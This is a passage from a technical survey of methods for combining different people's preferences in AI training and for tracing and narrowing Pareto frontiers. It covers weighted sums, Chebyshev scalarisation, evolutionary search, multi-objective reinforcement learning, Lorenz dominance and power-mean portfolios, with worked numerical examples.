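Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, sort users into types with different rewards and consider how to combine those rewards. Because choices don't determine the zero point of each type's rewards, they require a ranking of answers that stays the same whatever constant we add to a type's rewards. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums meet this requirement, which rules out the minimum and Nash welfare. They favour the plain average over users because unequal weights would need a strong justification, though they accept that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people. But averaging these rewards does not weight everyone's welfare equally if some people answer more carelessly than others.

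A designer who wants to rank answers by minimum utility must set each person's zero point some other way. For instance, Aouad and colleagues give one reference option a utility of zero for every user. This does not affect the ranking of answers by average utility, but a designer who used the minimum would be assuming that everyone is equally well off with that option.

If the labels are anonymous, we can't reliably tell even which answer has the higher average reward. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, 90% of users prefer a new answer to an old one by 0.5, and the other 10% find the new answer offensive and prefer the old one by 10.5. The average difference is 0.6 in favour of the old answer. Labellers would choose the new answer 56% of the time, as they would if everyone preferred it by 0.24. The anonymous data look the same in both cases, although the average favours the old answer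 in the first and the new one in the second. Shirali and colleagues prove that if choice probabilities vary continuously with rewards, no method can reliably recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous labels, however many there are.

Developers who ignore this and fit a single set of rewards to everyone's answers get a different kind of average. Aouad and colleagues show that, if the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, the fit gives less weight to users whose choices are more predictable. Under this assumption, the weight eventually falls in inverse proportion to the strength of a user's preferences, so the user's total influence levels off. Their conclusion that the fit ignores users with extremely strong preferences is therefore too strong.

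Knowing which answers came from the same person helps in estimating how much preferences vary. If each labeller faced the choice in the example twice, 34.9% would choose the new answer both times, compared with 31.4% if everyone had the same mild preference. Shirali and colleagues use this kind of estimate to make an approximate correction.

If a member of every type labels every pair, developers can recover the average ranking exactly with unlimited data, using only the cases in which all types agree. Suppose Ana's odds of choosing A over B are 2 to 1 and Ben's are 1 to 8. The odds that both choose A rather than both choosing B are the product of their individual odds, 2 to 8. In the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of a person's odds is the difference in reward between A and B for that person, so the logarithm of the product is the sum of Ana's and Ben's differences. Shirali and colleagues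 tested this method on a language model with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The learned rewards agreed with the true average in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for standard training on anonymous labels.

However, the method discards every disagreement. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, this is unavoidable for any consistent method that trains the model directly on the choices without first estimating rewards. They suggest estimating rewards separately for each type and averaging them, which uses all the data but requires more training and storage.

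Aouad and colleagues keep the labels anonymous and restrict the preferences instead. They assume that people's differences from the average are symmetric, so for everyone who likes an answer more than average, someone else likes it less by the same amount. If two answers then have the same average utility, labellers choose each half the time, and raising one answer's average raises its share. The majority therefore chooses the answer with the higher average utility, though its choice doesn't show how much higher. Their "sign estimator" fits rewards that match as many individual choices as possible, so with enough data it ranks each pair as the majority does.

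The example of the offended minority violates the symmetry assumption, since no group likes the new answer as intensely as that minority dislikes it. The sign estimator would choose the new answer there and get the average wrong. It did better in an experiment that did not impose symmetry. Aouad and colleagues had a language model imitate 200 survey respondents and compare 43,834 pairs of answers. The rewards from standard training disagreed with the population average on about 12% of the pairs, and those from the sign estimator on about 8%. Aouad and colleagues computed that average from utilities they had inferred from the simulated people's choice probabilities, assuming the same noise for each person. The experiment therefore tests how well the method recovers the average inferred strength of preference, which equals average welfare only if the assumption about noise is right and equal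 strength of preference means equal welfare.

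## Methods for tracing the frontier

Even with good estimates of everyone's welfare, a designer does not know in advance where the Pareto frontier lies. The time-sharing example had a simple formula for its frontier, but a trained system has too many possible policies to list, and evaluating one can take hours of computing. Algorithms therefore search for a limited number of efficient policies spread along the frontier. Most use scalarisation, which combines several objectives into one number that an ordinary optimiser can maximise. To find another point, the designer changes a setting, such as a weight, and runs the optimiser again.

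### Sweeping the weights of a sum

The simplest method is to maximise a weighted sum of individual welfare repeatedly, with different weights each time. If every weight is positive and the optimiser finds the true maximum, each run returns an efficient policy. Each set of weights requires a full optimisation.

This method can miss efficient policies however many weights the designer tries. Suppose the system has only three policies, which give Ana and Ben welfare of (10, 1), (5, 5) and (1, 10). No policy is a Pareto improvement on another, so all three are efficient.

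| Policy | Sum, Ana's weight 0.3 | Sum, Ana's weight 0.5 | Sum, Ana's weight 0.7 | Largest shortfall from (10, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 3.7 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 9 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (1, 10) | 7.3 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 9 |

If Ana's weight is w and Ben's is 1 − w, the two unequal policies score 1 + 9w and 10 − 9w. These scores add up to 11, so one of them is always at least 5.5. The equal policy always scores 5, so no weights select it, although it has the highest product and the highest minimum of the three. (A coin toss between the unequal policies would give both people 5.5 on average, but one of them would always end up with 1.)

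Weighted sums can also space the points badly. Wei and Niethammer (2021) warn in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* that evenly spaced weights often produce clumps of solutions. On the straight frontier of the time-sharing example, nearly all the solutions land on the two end points. The method is still common, and Wei and Niethammer point out that most algorithms for training fair classifiers use it, minimising the classifier's error plus a multiple of its unfairness.

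### Floors for everyone else

A designer can instead maximise one person's welfare subject to a floor for everyone else, then repeat with different floors. If the system maximises Ana's welfare in the three-policy case, a floor of 1 for Ben yields (10, 1), a floor of 3 yields (5, 5) and a floor of 7 yields (1, 10). No policy meets a floor above 10.

This method can reach every efficient vector, whatever the shape of the frontier. To reach an efficient vector e, the designer sets each floor at that person's level in e. Any policy that met the floors and gave Ana more than she has in e would be a Pareto improvement on e, which is impossible because e is efficient. But some floors lead to points that are only weakly efficient, such as (60, 10) when Ana's tasks run out early. As with a weight of zero, a second round of maximisation fixes this.

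Floors are easier to discuss than weights, because "Ben gets at least 5" has a clear meaning before anyone runs the algorithm. Some developers use floors in training language models for this reason. But constraints make the optimisation harder, and the designer doesn't know beforehand which floors the system can meet together. With many people, the designer also has to try combinations of floors for everyone but one.

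### Distance from an ideal point

Weighted Chebyshev scalarisation, named after the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev, starts from an ideal point z. It lists the highest welfare that each person can reach under any policy, and usually no single policy achieves it. The system then minimises the largest weighted shortfall from it,

max over i of λᵢ(zᵢ − uᵢ),

where uᵢ is person i's welfare and λᵢ is the weight on their shortfall.

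In the three-policy case, the ideal point is (10, 10). With equal weights, the largest shortfall from that point is 9 under either unequal policy and 5 under the equal one, so the system picks (5, 5). If the two weights add up to one, the system picks (5, 5) when Ana's weight is between about 0.36 and 0.64, (10, 1) when it is higher, and (1, 10) when it is lower. Varying the weights therefore finds all three policies.

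When everyone has the same ideal level, minimising the largest weighted shortfall with equal weights gives the same result as maximising the minimum welfare. The weights here serve only to search for efficient vectors, so using them does not commit anyone to giving the worst-off person priority. Any efficient vector e in which everyone falls short of their ideal minimises the largest weighted shortfall when people's weights are inversely proportional to their shortfalls in e. These weights make all the weighted shortfalls in e equal, so a vector with a smaller maximum would be better for everyone, which is impossible if e is efficient. Wei and Niethammer note that this method requires no more computation than a weighted sum.

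The method can also stop at a weakly efficient point. For example, (5, 5) and (5, 7) have the same largest shortfall from (10, 10). A second stage, which minimises the sum of the shortfalls among the tied policies, picks (5, 7).

Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, use this two-stage version for decisions such as admitting students or classifying drivers as high-risk. They measure unfairness in the decisions themselves and in their results, and lower numbers are better. They list three policies with unfairness of (0, 0.7), (0.4, 0.66) and (1, 0.5). A weighted sum prefers the middle policy to the first only if the weight on the first measure is below 0.09, and prefers it to the last only if that weight is above 0.21. No weight satisfies both conditions. With equal weights and an ideal of zero, the largest weighted numbers are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.5, so the Chebyshev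 method picks the middle policy. (The formulas given for the data would make the last number 0.9 instead of 0.5, and the middle policy would then dominate the last. The three points still illustrate the geometry.)

Bian and colleagues also compared the two methods on records of 18,276 Belgian motor insurance customers, after generating the missing premiums. Both methods produced almost the same revenue. Unfairness in results was 0.18 with the Chebyshev method and 0.48 with weighted sums, while unfairness in decisions was 0.03 and 0.00 respectively. In data on 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship programme, the Chebyshev method did better on both measures under one definition of fairness, but the two were nearly equal under another. The gap between the methods therefore depends on the problem, as expected from the geometry.

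### Smoothing the largest shortfall

The maximum has a practical defect. At any moment only the person with the largest weighted shortfall affects the score, so training can switch back and forth between people. The smooth version replaces the maximum with

μ log(Σ exp(λᵢ(zᵢ − uᵢ)/μ)),

where μ is a positive number that controls the smoothing. Everyone's shortfall now has some effect, and those with larger shortfalls have more.

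The smooth method gives nearly the same result as the ordinary maximum when μ is very small, and nearly the same ranking as a weighted sum when μ is very large. In the three-policy case with both weights equal to 1, it selects the equal policy while μ is below about 20. Above that, like the weighted sum, it does not select the equal policy.

In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested algorithms on simulated problems in which a city divides resources among competing needs. They tried several scalarisations and found smooth Chebyshev the most robust on strongly non-convex frontiers, but they give no figures for that comparison. The ideal point is unknown at the start of training, so they use the best value found so far for each objective, updating it during training.

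Smoothing did not solve the hardest problems. On a smooth, convex frontier, the system covered essentially all of the area under the true frontier. On two problems whose frontiers were non-convex and broken into separate pieces, it covered only 28% and 30%, though this was still more than any of the three rival algorithms covered. One difficulty was that some objectives gave no reward until production passed a threshold, and the system often used up resources without reaching it.

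### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary algorithms improve a whole population of policies at once and need no weights. Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published the best-known one, NSGA-II, in 2002. Each generation has five steps:

1. Measure the welfare vector of every policy in the population.
2. Give rank 1 to the policies that no other policy dominates, set them aside, give rank 2 to those that nothing left dominates, and so on.
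3. Within each rank, favour policies whose welfare vectors are far from their neighbours', and always favour those at the extremes.
4. Create new policies by combining and randomly altering the favoured ones.
5. Pool the old and new policies, keep the better half by rank and then by spacing, and start again.

If the population contains the three policies from the example plus (4, 4) and (3, 2), those three get rank 1, (4, 4) gets rank 2 and (3, 2) gets rank 3. The policy (5, 5) stays in the population even though it does not maximize any weighted sum.

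NSGA-II works on frontiers of any shape, and the designer only needs to be able to measure welfare. But it guarantees only that none of the surviving rank 1 policies dominates another, so the final policies may not be efficient. It also needs many measurements, about 20,000 for a population of 100 over 200 generations. That is feasible for a fast simulation but not if each measurement requires training a language model. Jiang and colleagues write that evolutionary methods also adapt poorly to complex, high-dimensional tasks and have trouble keeping their solutions diverse.

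### Decisions that unfold over time

When a system makes a long series of decisions, even a small problem has an enormous number of policies. Reinforcement learning has two main ways of dealing with this.

A convex coverage set contains a best policy for every weighted sum. A designer needs nothing more if the final choice is certain to maximise some weighted sum, even if the weights are not yet settled. An algorithm called optimistic linear support builds this set by choosing which weights to try next, which avoids the runs that random choices would waste. With two people, it first finds the best policy for each of them. In the three-policy case these are (10, 1) and (1, 10), which tie at 5.5 when the weights are equal. If another policy beats both at any weights, it must also beat them at the tie, so the algorithm tries equal weights next. It finds nothing above 5.5 and stops after three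 runs. If the system also had a policy worth (7, 7), the algorithm would find it at the tie, then check the two new ties, where Ana's weight is 2/3 and 1/3, and stop after five runs.

This saves a lot, but the set leaves out (5, 5), so a designer who might later want to maximise the product or the minimum needs the full frontier.

Pareto Q-learning, which Kristof Van Moffaert and Ann Nowé published in 2014, searches for the entire Pareto frontier. For each action in each situation, ordinary Q-learning stores one number that estimates the total reward that will follow. Pareto Q-learning stores a set of vectors instead. After each action, the algorithm updates its estimate of the immediate reward vector. It then collects the vectors stored for all the actions available in the next situation, discards the dominated ones, multiplies the rest by the discount factor and adds the estimated immediate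 reward vector to each.

The algorithm can safely discard dominated vectors because earlier rewards add the same amounts to every vector. If (4, 4) is better than (3, 2) for both people, it will still be better whatever they received before. Earlier rewards can, however, change which vector has the higher product. For future rewards alone, (5, 5) has a higher product than (10, 1). But if Ben has already received 9 and Ana nothing, the totals are (5, 14) and (10, 10), and the second has the higher product. The algorithm therefore has to keep both vectors until the end.

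If actions have predictable effects and the system explores enough, Pareto Q-learning finds every efficient vector that a policy without randomisation can produce, including those that weighted sums miss. But the sets of vectors it stores can become unmanageably large. Suppose each slot of the day is worth twice as much as the one before, and the system can give each slot to either Ana or Ben. Every sequence of choices splits the same total differently, so all are efficient, and 20 slots produce more than a million vectors.

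### One language model for many trade-offs

Training a separate language model for every weighting of the objectives is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to cover many trade-offs at once. In 2023, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed rewarded soups, a method that trains one model per objective from the same starting model, then averages their parameters to get intermediate trade-offs. For example, to put 70% of the weight on helpfulness and 30% on harmlessness, the developer adds 70% of each parameter from the helpful model to 30% of the same parameter from the harmless one. Two objectives therefore require only two training runs, however many trade-offs users want. However, training never optimises the averaged models, so they may not be Pareto-efficient.

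A more recent approach trains a single model and states the desired trade-off in the prompt. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the user's question and reward the model with the corresponding weighted sum. They found that training mostly on balanced percentages worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but that the frontier for humour and helpfulness collapsed unless training included more extreme percentages.

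Their method, MAESTRO, adjusts the mix during training. It measures the weighted reward at randomly drawn percentages, then shifts future draws towards those where the reward is lowest. Lee and colleagues report the best frontiers on most of their tasks with 8.95 hours of computing on a graphics processor (GPU), about a tenth of the time separate models required. But a low reward does not always mean the model is undertrained, so the method may keep training on percentages for which no model could do well. Weighted sums also still tend to pick the extremes where the frontier is straight.

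In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained nine systems on weighted sums in a small simulation of a fisherman who can either fish or gather wood. The weight on wood ran from 0.1 to 0.9, and one objective dominated the results. Their alternative also penalises any gap between the average rewards and the target numbers in the prompt, such as 30% wood and 70% fish. These targets make sense only if the rewards are on comparable scales. In the simulation, one system trained this way followed the requested trade-offs closely. They also applied the method to a language model with 7 billion parameters on a single GPU. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) addresses a related problem by training a model to give more distinguishable responses to different stated preferences.

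In *UC-MOA* (2025), Cheng, Cai and colleagues replace percentages, which can't represent every preference, with a library of utility functions. Each function is a small neural network whose output rises whenever any reward rises, and training makes the functions differ so that they represent different tastes. For every answer in the training data, the researchers find the function that ranks it highest relative to other answers and add that function's number to the prompt. The model learns what kind of answer goes with each number. Users can later state weights or score a few sample answers, and the system chooses the function that fits best. Since the functions don't have to be weighted sums, the library could include one that scores rewards of (5, 5) above both (10, 1) and (1, 10).

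Cheng and colleagues compared the cost of training for ten trade-offs between two rewards:

| Method | GPU hours, assistant task | GPU hours, summary task |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each set of weights | 726.5 | 216.9 |
| Rewarded soups | 69.5 | 15.9 |
| Reward targets written in the prompt | 20.3 | 5.7 |
| UC-MOA, two rounds of further training | 11.3 | 2.8 |

Cheng and colleagues also asked twelve volunteers to compare UC-MOA's answers with those of the method that writes reward targets in the prompt. The volunteers judged how well each answer combined humour and helpfulness, and chose UC-MOA's in 46 of 60 comparisons. The result is encouraging, but all the votes concerned the same five prompts, so they are weaker evidence than 60 independent comparisons would be. Cheng and colleagues also prove that the model's policies are efficient if it finds the best policy for each utility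 function, but fine-tuning on selected answers does not ensure that it will.

The objectives in these experiments are qualities of text, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, rather than the welfare of particular people. A company can therefore give Ana a funny assistant and Ben a serious one. But if the objectives are Ana's and Ben's welfare under a shared policy, the same point on the frontier applies to both. The algorithms would still work with a separate reward model for each person, but whoever wrote a prompt such as "80% Ana, 20% Ben" would decide how much each of them counted.

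### How researchers score a frontier

The most common score for a set of solutions is its hypervolume. With two people, each welfare vector and a fixed reference point are opposite corners of a rectangle, and the hypervolume is the total area that the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. With three people it is a volume, and the definition extends to any number of people.

If the reference point is (0, 0), the three policies cover an area of 35: 10 where Ana's welfare is between 0 and 1, 20 where it is between 1 and 5, and 5 where it is between 5 and 10. A weighted sweep misses (5, 5), which reduces the area to 19, a loss of almost half. Adding a policy never reduces the hypervolume, and replacing a policy with a Pareto improvement increases it unless another policy already covers the extra area.

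The score depends on the reference point. If the reference point moves to (1, 1), the unequal policies add nothing and (5, 5) accounts for the whole area of 16. A set with a higher score also does not necessarily contain a better choice. With the reference point at (0, 0), the pair (10, 1) and (1, 10) scores 19 and (4, 4) alone scores 16, but a designer who wants to maximise the product of the two welfare values would prefer (4, 4).

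Hypervolume also doesn't show whether a model follows the preference in its prompt, since a model could produce good results but match them to the wrong requests. Jiang and colleagues therefore also measure the share of a model's results that none of its other results dominates, and use an ordering score to check whether each objective rises as its stated weight rises. On one problem, an algorithm called Pareto Set Learning reached 0.92 of the ideal hypervolume, slightly above the 0.90 for their own system. But only 27% of Pareto Set Learning's results were undominated, compared with 86% for their system, and its ordering score was 0.65, compared with 0.92. If the objectives were people, a low ordering score would mean that giving Ben more weight often failed to help him. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) also reports both hypervolume and compliance with stated preferences.

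### Why more people mean a larger frontier

Each additional person makes it less likely that one policy is better for everyone. If the welfare numbers are independent random draws, the chance that one of two policies dominates the other is 50% with two people but only about 0.2% with ten. Among 1,000 such policies, an average of about 7 are undominated with two people, 157 with five and 765 with ten. Real interests often overlap, so the undominated set grows more slowly, but with enough people Pareto efficiency alone rules out very little. This also weakens NSGA-II, because nearly all its candidate policies get rank 1 and only spacing guides the search.

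The number of weight combinations to try also grows with the number of people. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 ways to divide a total weight of one between two people, 66 among three, 1,001 among five and 92,378 among ten. Calculating the hypervolume takes much more computation too.

A single model that takes the weights as an input avoids the need to train a separate model for each combination of weights. Jiang and colleagues tested theirs with up to 20 objectives and still got an ordering score of 0.89. The test was easy, because each objective depended only on its own product and always rose with it. Even if the training works, nobody can inspect a frontier in 20 dimensions, so people need a short list of policies to choose from.

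### Noisy welfare estimates

The algorithms so far use the true welfare numbers. In *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) studied systems that have to rely on predictions. In their model, a decision-maker chooses which people to approve, for instance for a loan. Approving someone yields a profit p and changes welfare by w. If α is the weight on welfare, the best rule approves everyone for whom (1 − α)p + αw is at least zero, and changing α traces the frontier. Welfare is summed over everyone affected, so the frontier has only two objectives, profit and total welfare, however many people there are.

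With predicted scores, the best achievable frontier can never lie outside the one for exact scores. Rolf and colleagues also limit how much the decision-maker can lose by treating the predictions as exact. A mistake occurs only when the predicted and true weighted scores fall on opposite sides of zero, and it then costs no more than the error in the prediction. The average loss is therefore at most

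(1 − α) × the average error in p + α × the average error in w.

If the average error is 2 for profit and 6 for welfare, the limit is 4 at equal weights and 5.6 when welfare has a weight of 0.9. The same reasoning applies if p is each decision's effect on Ana and w is its effect on Ben. If the system has less data about Ben, its choices are least reliable at the end of the frontier that favours him.

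Prediction errors also do more damage when objectives conflict. For normally distributed scores, Rolf and colleagues derive a guaranteed minimum for the share of the best possible weighted total that the decision-maker achieves. If two objectives have equal weights and the prediction errors have 30% of the spread of the true scores, this minimum is 61% when the objectives have a correlation of 0.5, but 16% when the correlation is −0.5. The minimum falls because opposed effects largely cancel in the weighted total, so a given error is more likely to reverse a decision. Actual performance may be much better than these minimums.

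An estimated frontier can also look better than it is. Suppose 100 policies all truly give Ana and Ben (5, 5), and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate for Ana will be about 7.5, and the apparent frontier will consist of policies with lucky errors. Testing the policies on fresh data reduces this bias. Wei and Niethammer do this, but they then discard the policies that look dominated in the test data, which reintroduces some of the bias. Testing the remaining policies again on new data would give a less biased estimate.

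A designer can also make the opposite mistake and discard a good policy because of an unlucky estimate. To guard against this, Bian and colleagues keep every policy whose score is within a small margin of the best. They prove that if the margin is large enough to cover both the estimation error and the gaps between the weights tried, the estimated set includes every efficient policy. It will also include some slightly inefficient ones, but with more data the designer can shrink the margin and remove them.

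## Narrowing the frontier to a few policies

When there are too many efficient policies to compare one by one, a designer can shorten the list by committing to a principle that many welfare functions share, rather than choosing a single function. Lorenz dominance removes a policy if another is more equal and has at least as much total welfare. A portfolio keeps a few policies chosen so that, for every p up to 1, at least one comes close to the highest attainable power mean. Both methods require everyone's welfare to be measured on the same scale.

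### Lorenz dominance

Sorting a welfare vector from lowest to highest and replacing each entry with the running total gives its Lorenz vector. The first entry is the welfare of the worst-off person, the second is the total for the two worst-off, and the last is the total for everyone. One welfare vector Lorenz-dominates another if its Lorenz vector is at least as high in every entry and higher in at least one. The name comes from the economist Max Lorenz, who drew curves of cumulative income in 1905.

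*Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of (8, 0) and (5, 3). Their Lorenz vectors are (0, 8) and (3, 8), so (5, 3) dominates. But (3, 4), whose Lorenz vector is (3, 7), does not dominate (8, 0) because its total is lower. Lorenz dominance therefore can't be used to decide whether greater equality is worth a loss in total welfare.

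A designer who plans to use a generalised Gini function, but hasn't chosen the weights, loses nothing by applying this rule. For two people, ω times the lower welfare plus 1 − ω times the higher can also be written as

(2ω − 1) × lower welfare + (1 − ω) × total welfare.

Both multipliers are positive when ω is between one half and one, so a vector that Lorenz-dominates another scores higher under every such function. It also scores higher under every power mean with a finite p below 1, as long as everyone has positive welfare.

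How much the rule removes depends on the problem. When each of 20 slots is worth twice as much as the one before, the roughly one million efficient vectors all have the same total, so the rule keeps only the two most equal ones. In these, one person gets the last slot and the other gets the rest.

In the time-sharing example, the rule removes only the third of the frontier where Ben is better off than Ana. For example, (60, 20) dominates (20, 40) because the worse-off person has 20 in both and the better-off person has more in the first. This comparison ignores which person is which, so someone who thinks Ben has a special claim to the system's time would reject it. Every split where Ana is better off remains, including (100, 0), because moving towards equality lowers the total.

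### Adjusting how much the rule removes

Michailidis and colleagues add a parameter λ between 0 and 1. They take a weighted sum of the sorted vector and the Lorenz vector, with weights λ and 1 − λ, and compare the results entry by entry. For two people, a more equal vector dominates a less equal one if the better-off person's loss is at most 1 − λ times the worse-off person's gain. At λ = 0.5, (7, 2) dominates (8, 0) because one person loses 1 and the other gains 2. The vector (5, 3) no longer dominates (8, 0), because the loss and the gain are both 3.

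Michailidis and colleagues prove that raising λ never removes a policy from the list. Even at λ = 1, the list can be shorter than the Pareto frontier because that setting compares sorted vectors. For example, (4, 2) dominates (1, 3), although neither is a Pareto improvement on the other. Setting λ = 0 gives plain Lorenz dominance, which does not remove (100, 0) from the time-sharing frontier, so no higher λ removes it either. To exclude it, a designer needs another requirement, such as a minimum for Ben.

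A single neural network is trained to find policies on the shortened frontier. It takes the current situation, the time left and a target reward for each group, and chooses an action. The network learns by imitating past attempts. The training program keeps the attempts closest to the Lorenz front, which is the set of reward vectors that no other vector Lorenz-dominates, and then sets slightly higher targets. Because very unequal vectors like (8, 0) can stay on that front, two variants of the method steer towards a single reference point instead. One uses the highest total found so far, split evenly among the groups, and the other uses the average of the vectors on the front.

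Michailidis and colleagues tested the method by planning a public transport line in simulations of Xi'an and Amsterdam. They divided each city's neighbourhoods into two to ten groups by house price, and rewarded the system for the share of each group's travel demand that the line met. In Xi'an, a similar network that aimed at the whole Pareto frontier returned fewer than ten policies with up to three groups, but more than sixty with ten groups. The Lorenz version returned fewer than ten for every number of groups, although the variant with the evenly split reference point returned many more with over six groups.

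The Lorenz network also scored higher on total welfare multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. This was expected, since it was trained to find equal outcomes. More surprisingly, it covered more hypervolume than the Pareto network when there were more than four groups. The true Lorenz front is part of the Pareto frontier and cannot cover more hypervolume, so the Pareto network must have failed to learn the full frontier in 30,000 training steps. With more training, the Pareto network could cover more.

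### Policies for every set of rank weights

Siddique and colleagues narrow the frontier by training directly on the generalised Gini function. Their network takes the rank weights as an input, so one training process produces a policy for each set of weights. They start from an algorithm called Envelope, which chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of predicted rewards, and replace that sum with the Gini score.

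A second version also gives the network the rewards that each person has already received. In Siddique and colleagues' example, two people have received (10, 0) so far, and the weights are 0.8 for the worse-off person and 0.2 for the better-off. One action adds (0, 10) and the other adds (5, 5). The actions score 2 and 5 on future rewards alone. With past rewards included, the totals are (10, 10) and (15, 5), which score 10 and 7, so the first action is better.

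Their third version chooses actions at random with learned probabilities, which can even out people's rewards, but only on average. Siddique and colleagues claim that the convex coverage set, which holds a best policy for every weighted sum, always contains a best policy for the Gini function. This is true if the system can randomise, but it can be false otherwise. For example, if the only policies are (10, 1), (5, 5) and (1, 10), and the Gini function gives the worse-off person a weight of 0.9 and the other person 0.1, then (5, 5) scores 5 and the others score 1.9, but no weighted sum selects (5, 5). With randomising, a coin toss between the two unequal policies gives each person an expected 5.5, which is better than (5, 5).

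They tested the three versions on simulations of an endangered predator and its endangered prey, a grid with three kinds of resource, and an online shop that advertises seven products. All three versions achieved higher Gini scores than Envelope and two other algorithms. In the species simulation, they also gave balanced results for weights they had not been trained on: (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1). (If the larger weight always goes to the worse-off, as the Gini function requires, the first and last are the same test.) The objectives were populations, resources and sales, so the experiments show that the training works but not how it affects people.

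The sets of policies were still long, with the randomising version returning an average of about 15, 36 and 51 policies in the three simulations. Siddique and colleagues see this variety as an advantage because users may have different preferences, but a committee would still need to shorten the list.

### A portfolio for every power mean

Kim and colleagues first set how good the list of policies must be, then try to keep it short. Their α-approximate portfolio is a set of policies such that, for every exponent p from minus infinity to 1, at least one policy reaches a fraction α of the best attainable power mean.

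On the time-sharing frontier, (50, 25) alone achieves α = 0.75. Its average is 37.5 out of a possible 50, and its minimum is 25 out of a possible 33.3. Both ratios are 0.75, and the ratio is higher for every p in between. Adding (100, 0) and (33.3, 33.3) raises α to about 0.92, so three policies can represent the infinitely many on the frontier.

A computer can't check every p separately, so the method relies on the fact that a vector's power mean never falls as p rises. Write M_p(π) for the power mean of policy π and V(p) for the best attainable one, which also never falls as p rises. Suppose M_a(π) is at least αV(b) for some a below b. Then for any q between a and b,

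M_q(π) ≥ M_a(π) ≥ αV(b) ≥ αV(q).

One comparison between the two ends of an interval therefore proves that π is good enough everywhere inside it. The search uses this as follows:

1. Start at p = −ln N / ln(1/α), where N is the number of people, and find the best policy π for that p.
2. Set a to the current p and b to 1. If M_a(π) is at least αV(b), π covers the whole interval, so go to step 4.
3. Otherwise, find V(q) for the midpoint q. If M_a(π) is at least √α × V(q), move a up to q. If not, move b down to q. Repeat the comparison from step 2 with the new a and b.
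4. Add π to the portfolio. If b is 1, stop. Otherwise make b the new p, find the best policy for it, and return to step 2.

The search starts at a value of p low enough that the best policy there is also good enough for every lower p and for the minimum itself. This is because, when p is negative, the power mean is at most N^(−1/p) times the minimum, and this factor is exactly 1/α at the starting value. With twelve groups and α = 0.9, the search starts at about p = −23.6.

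Step 3 limits the portfolio's size. The search moves b below 1 only when V(b) is more than M_a(π)/√α, so each new p, except perhaps the last, raises the best attainable value by a factor of at least 1/√α. If every reward lies between a positive minimum and κ times that minimum, the best value can rise by a factor of at most κ in total. The number of policies is therefore at most about 2 ln κ / ln(1/α), plus one. This limit doesn't depend on the number of people. With κ = 10 and α = 0.9, it is about 45.

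The search does not always find the shortest list. For α = 0.9 on the time-sharing frontier, it returns five policies, and the last two, (96.1, 1.9) and (99.9, 0.04), are almost the same. The three policies above do better with a shorter list.

### Taxis, disaster relief and health calls

Kim and colleagues tested the method on three problems. Two are simulations, in which a taxi divides its time among four routes and an aid agency shares supplies among 12 clusters of neighbourhoods after a disaster. The third uses data on 2,100 participants in the charity ARMMAN's mobile health programme for mothers in India. The programme sends automated voice messages, and each week health workers can telephone a limited number of participants to keep them engaged. The candidate policies favour different social groups, and a language model helped to write the reward functions behind them. *Balancing Act*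 (2024), the earlier work on those reward functions, selected one function by the sum, product or minimum of its scores for different parts of a request.

For each list of policies, the table gives the lowest fraction of the best power mean that the list reached at any tested value of p. The comparison lists contained either the best policies for random values of p or policies drawn at random, with results averaged over ten draws. A run means finding the best policy for one value of p.

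| Problem | Policies in list | Line search | Random p | Random policies | Runs for line search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster relief | 1 | 0.706 | 0.647 | 0.534 | 2 |
| Disaster relief | 2 | 0.904 | 0.890 | 0.568 | 9 |
| Disaster relief | 5 | 1.000 | 0.889 | 0.627 | 62 |
| Health calls | 1 | 0.924 | 0.716 | 0.479 | 2 |
| Health calls | 2 | 0.982 | 0.941 | 0.545 | 7 |
| Health calls | 7 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.667 | 69 |
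| Taxi | 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 17 |
| Taxi | 2 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 30 |
| Taxi | 3 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 44 |
| Taxi | 8 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 118 |
| Taxi | 10 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 144 |

On the health problem, seven policies reached a coverage of 1.000, compared with 0.667 for seven random policies. Random policies are a weak baseline, however, and trying random values of p reached 0.953. Two policies from the line search reached 0.982, so a health worker who had to explain the options to colleagues might prefer the shorter list.

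The score of 1.000 is also relative to the policies searched. Kim and colleagues searched 200 policies that they had prepared beforehand for the health problem, and 10,000 for disaster relief. A list can score 1.000 by matching the best of these policies, even if a much better policy was not among them.

The taxi results are irregular. The two-policy list did worse than the one-policy list, and the eight-policy list scored 0.87, below its target of 0.9. Adding a policy to an existing list can never lower its score, but these lists came from separate searches, each with a different α. Kim and colleagues attribute the eight-policy shortfall to randomness in training and the difficulty of finding truly optimal policies. The guarantee assumes that every run finds the best policy, so where training is unreliable, a designer should test the finished list instead of relying on the target α.

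Each run takes little compute when the policies already exist, but 144 training runs for ten taxi policies would take a lot. Kim and colleagues therefore propose a shortcut that uses a fixed number of runs. It tries a very low p, then p = 1, and then keeps testing the midpoint of whichever interval looks worst covered. Each run adds one policy. On the health problem, the shortcut reached 0.990 in seven runs, while the full search needed 69 runs to gain its last 0.01. On disaster relief, the shortcut stayed at 0.921 from the second run to the fifth. It has no guarantee, but it is more practical when each run means training a large model.

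### What a short list hides

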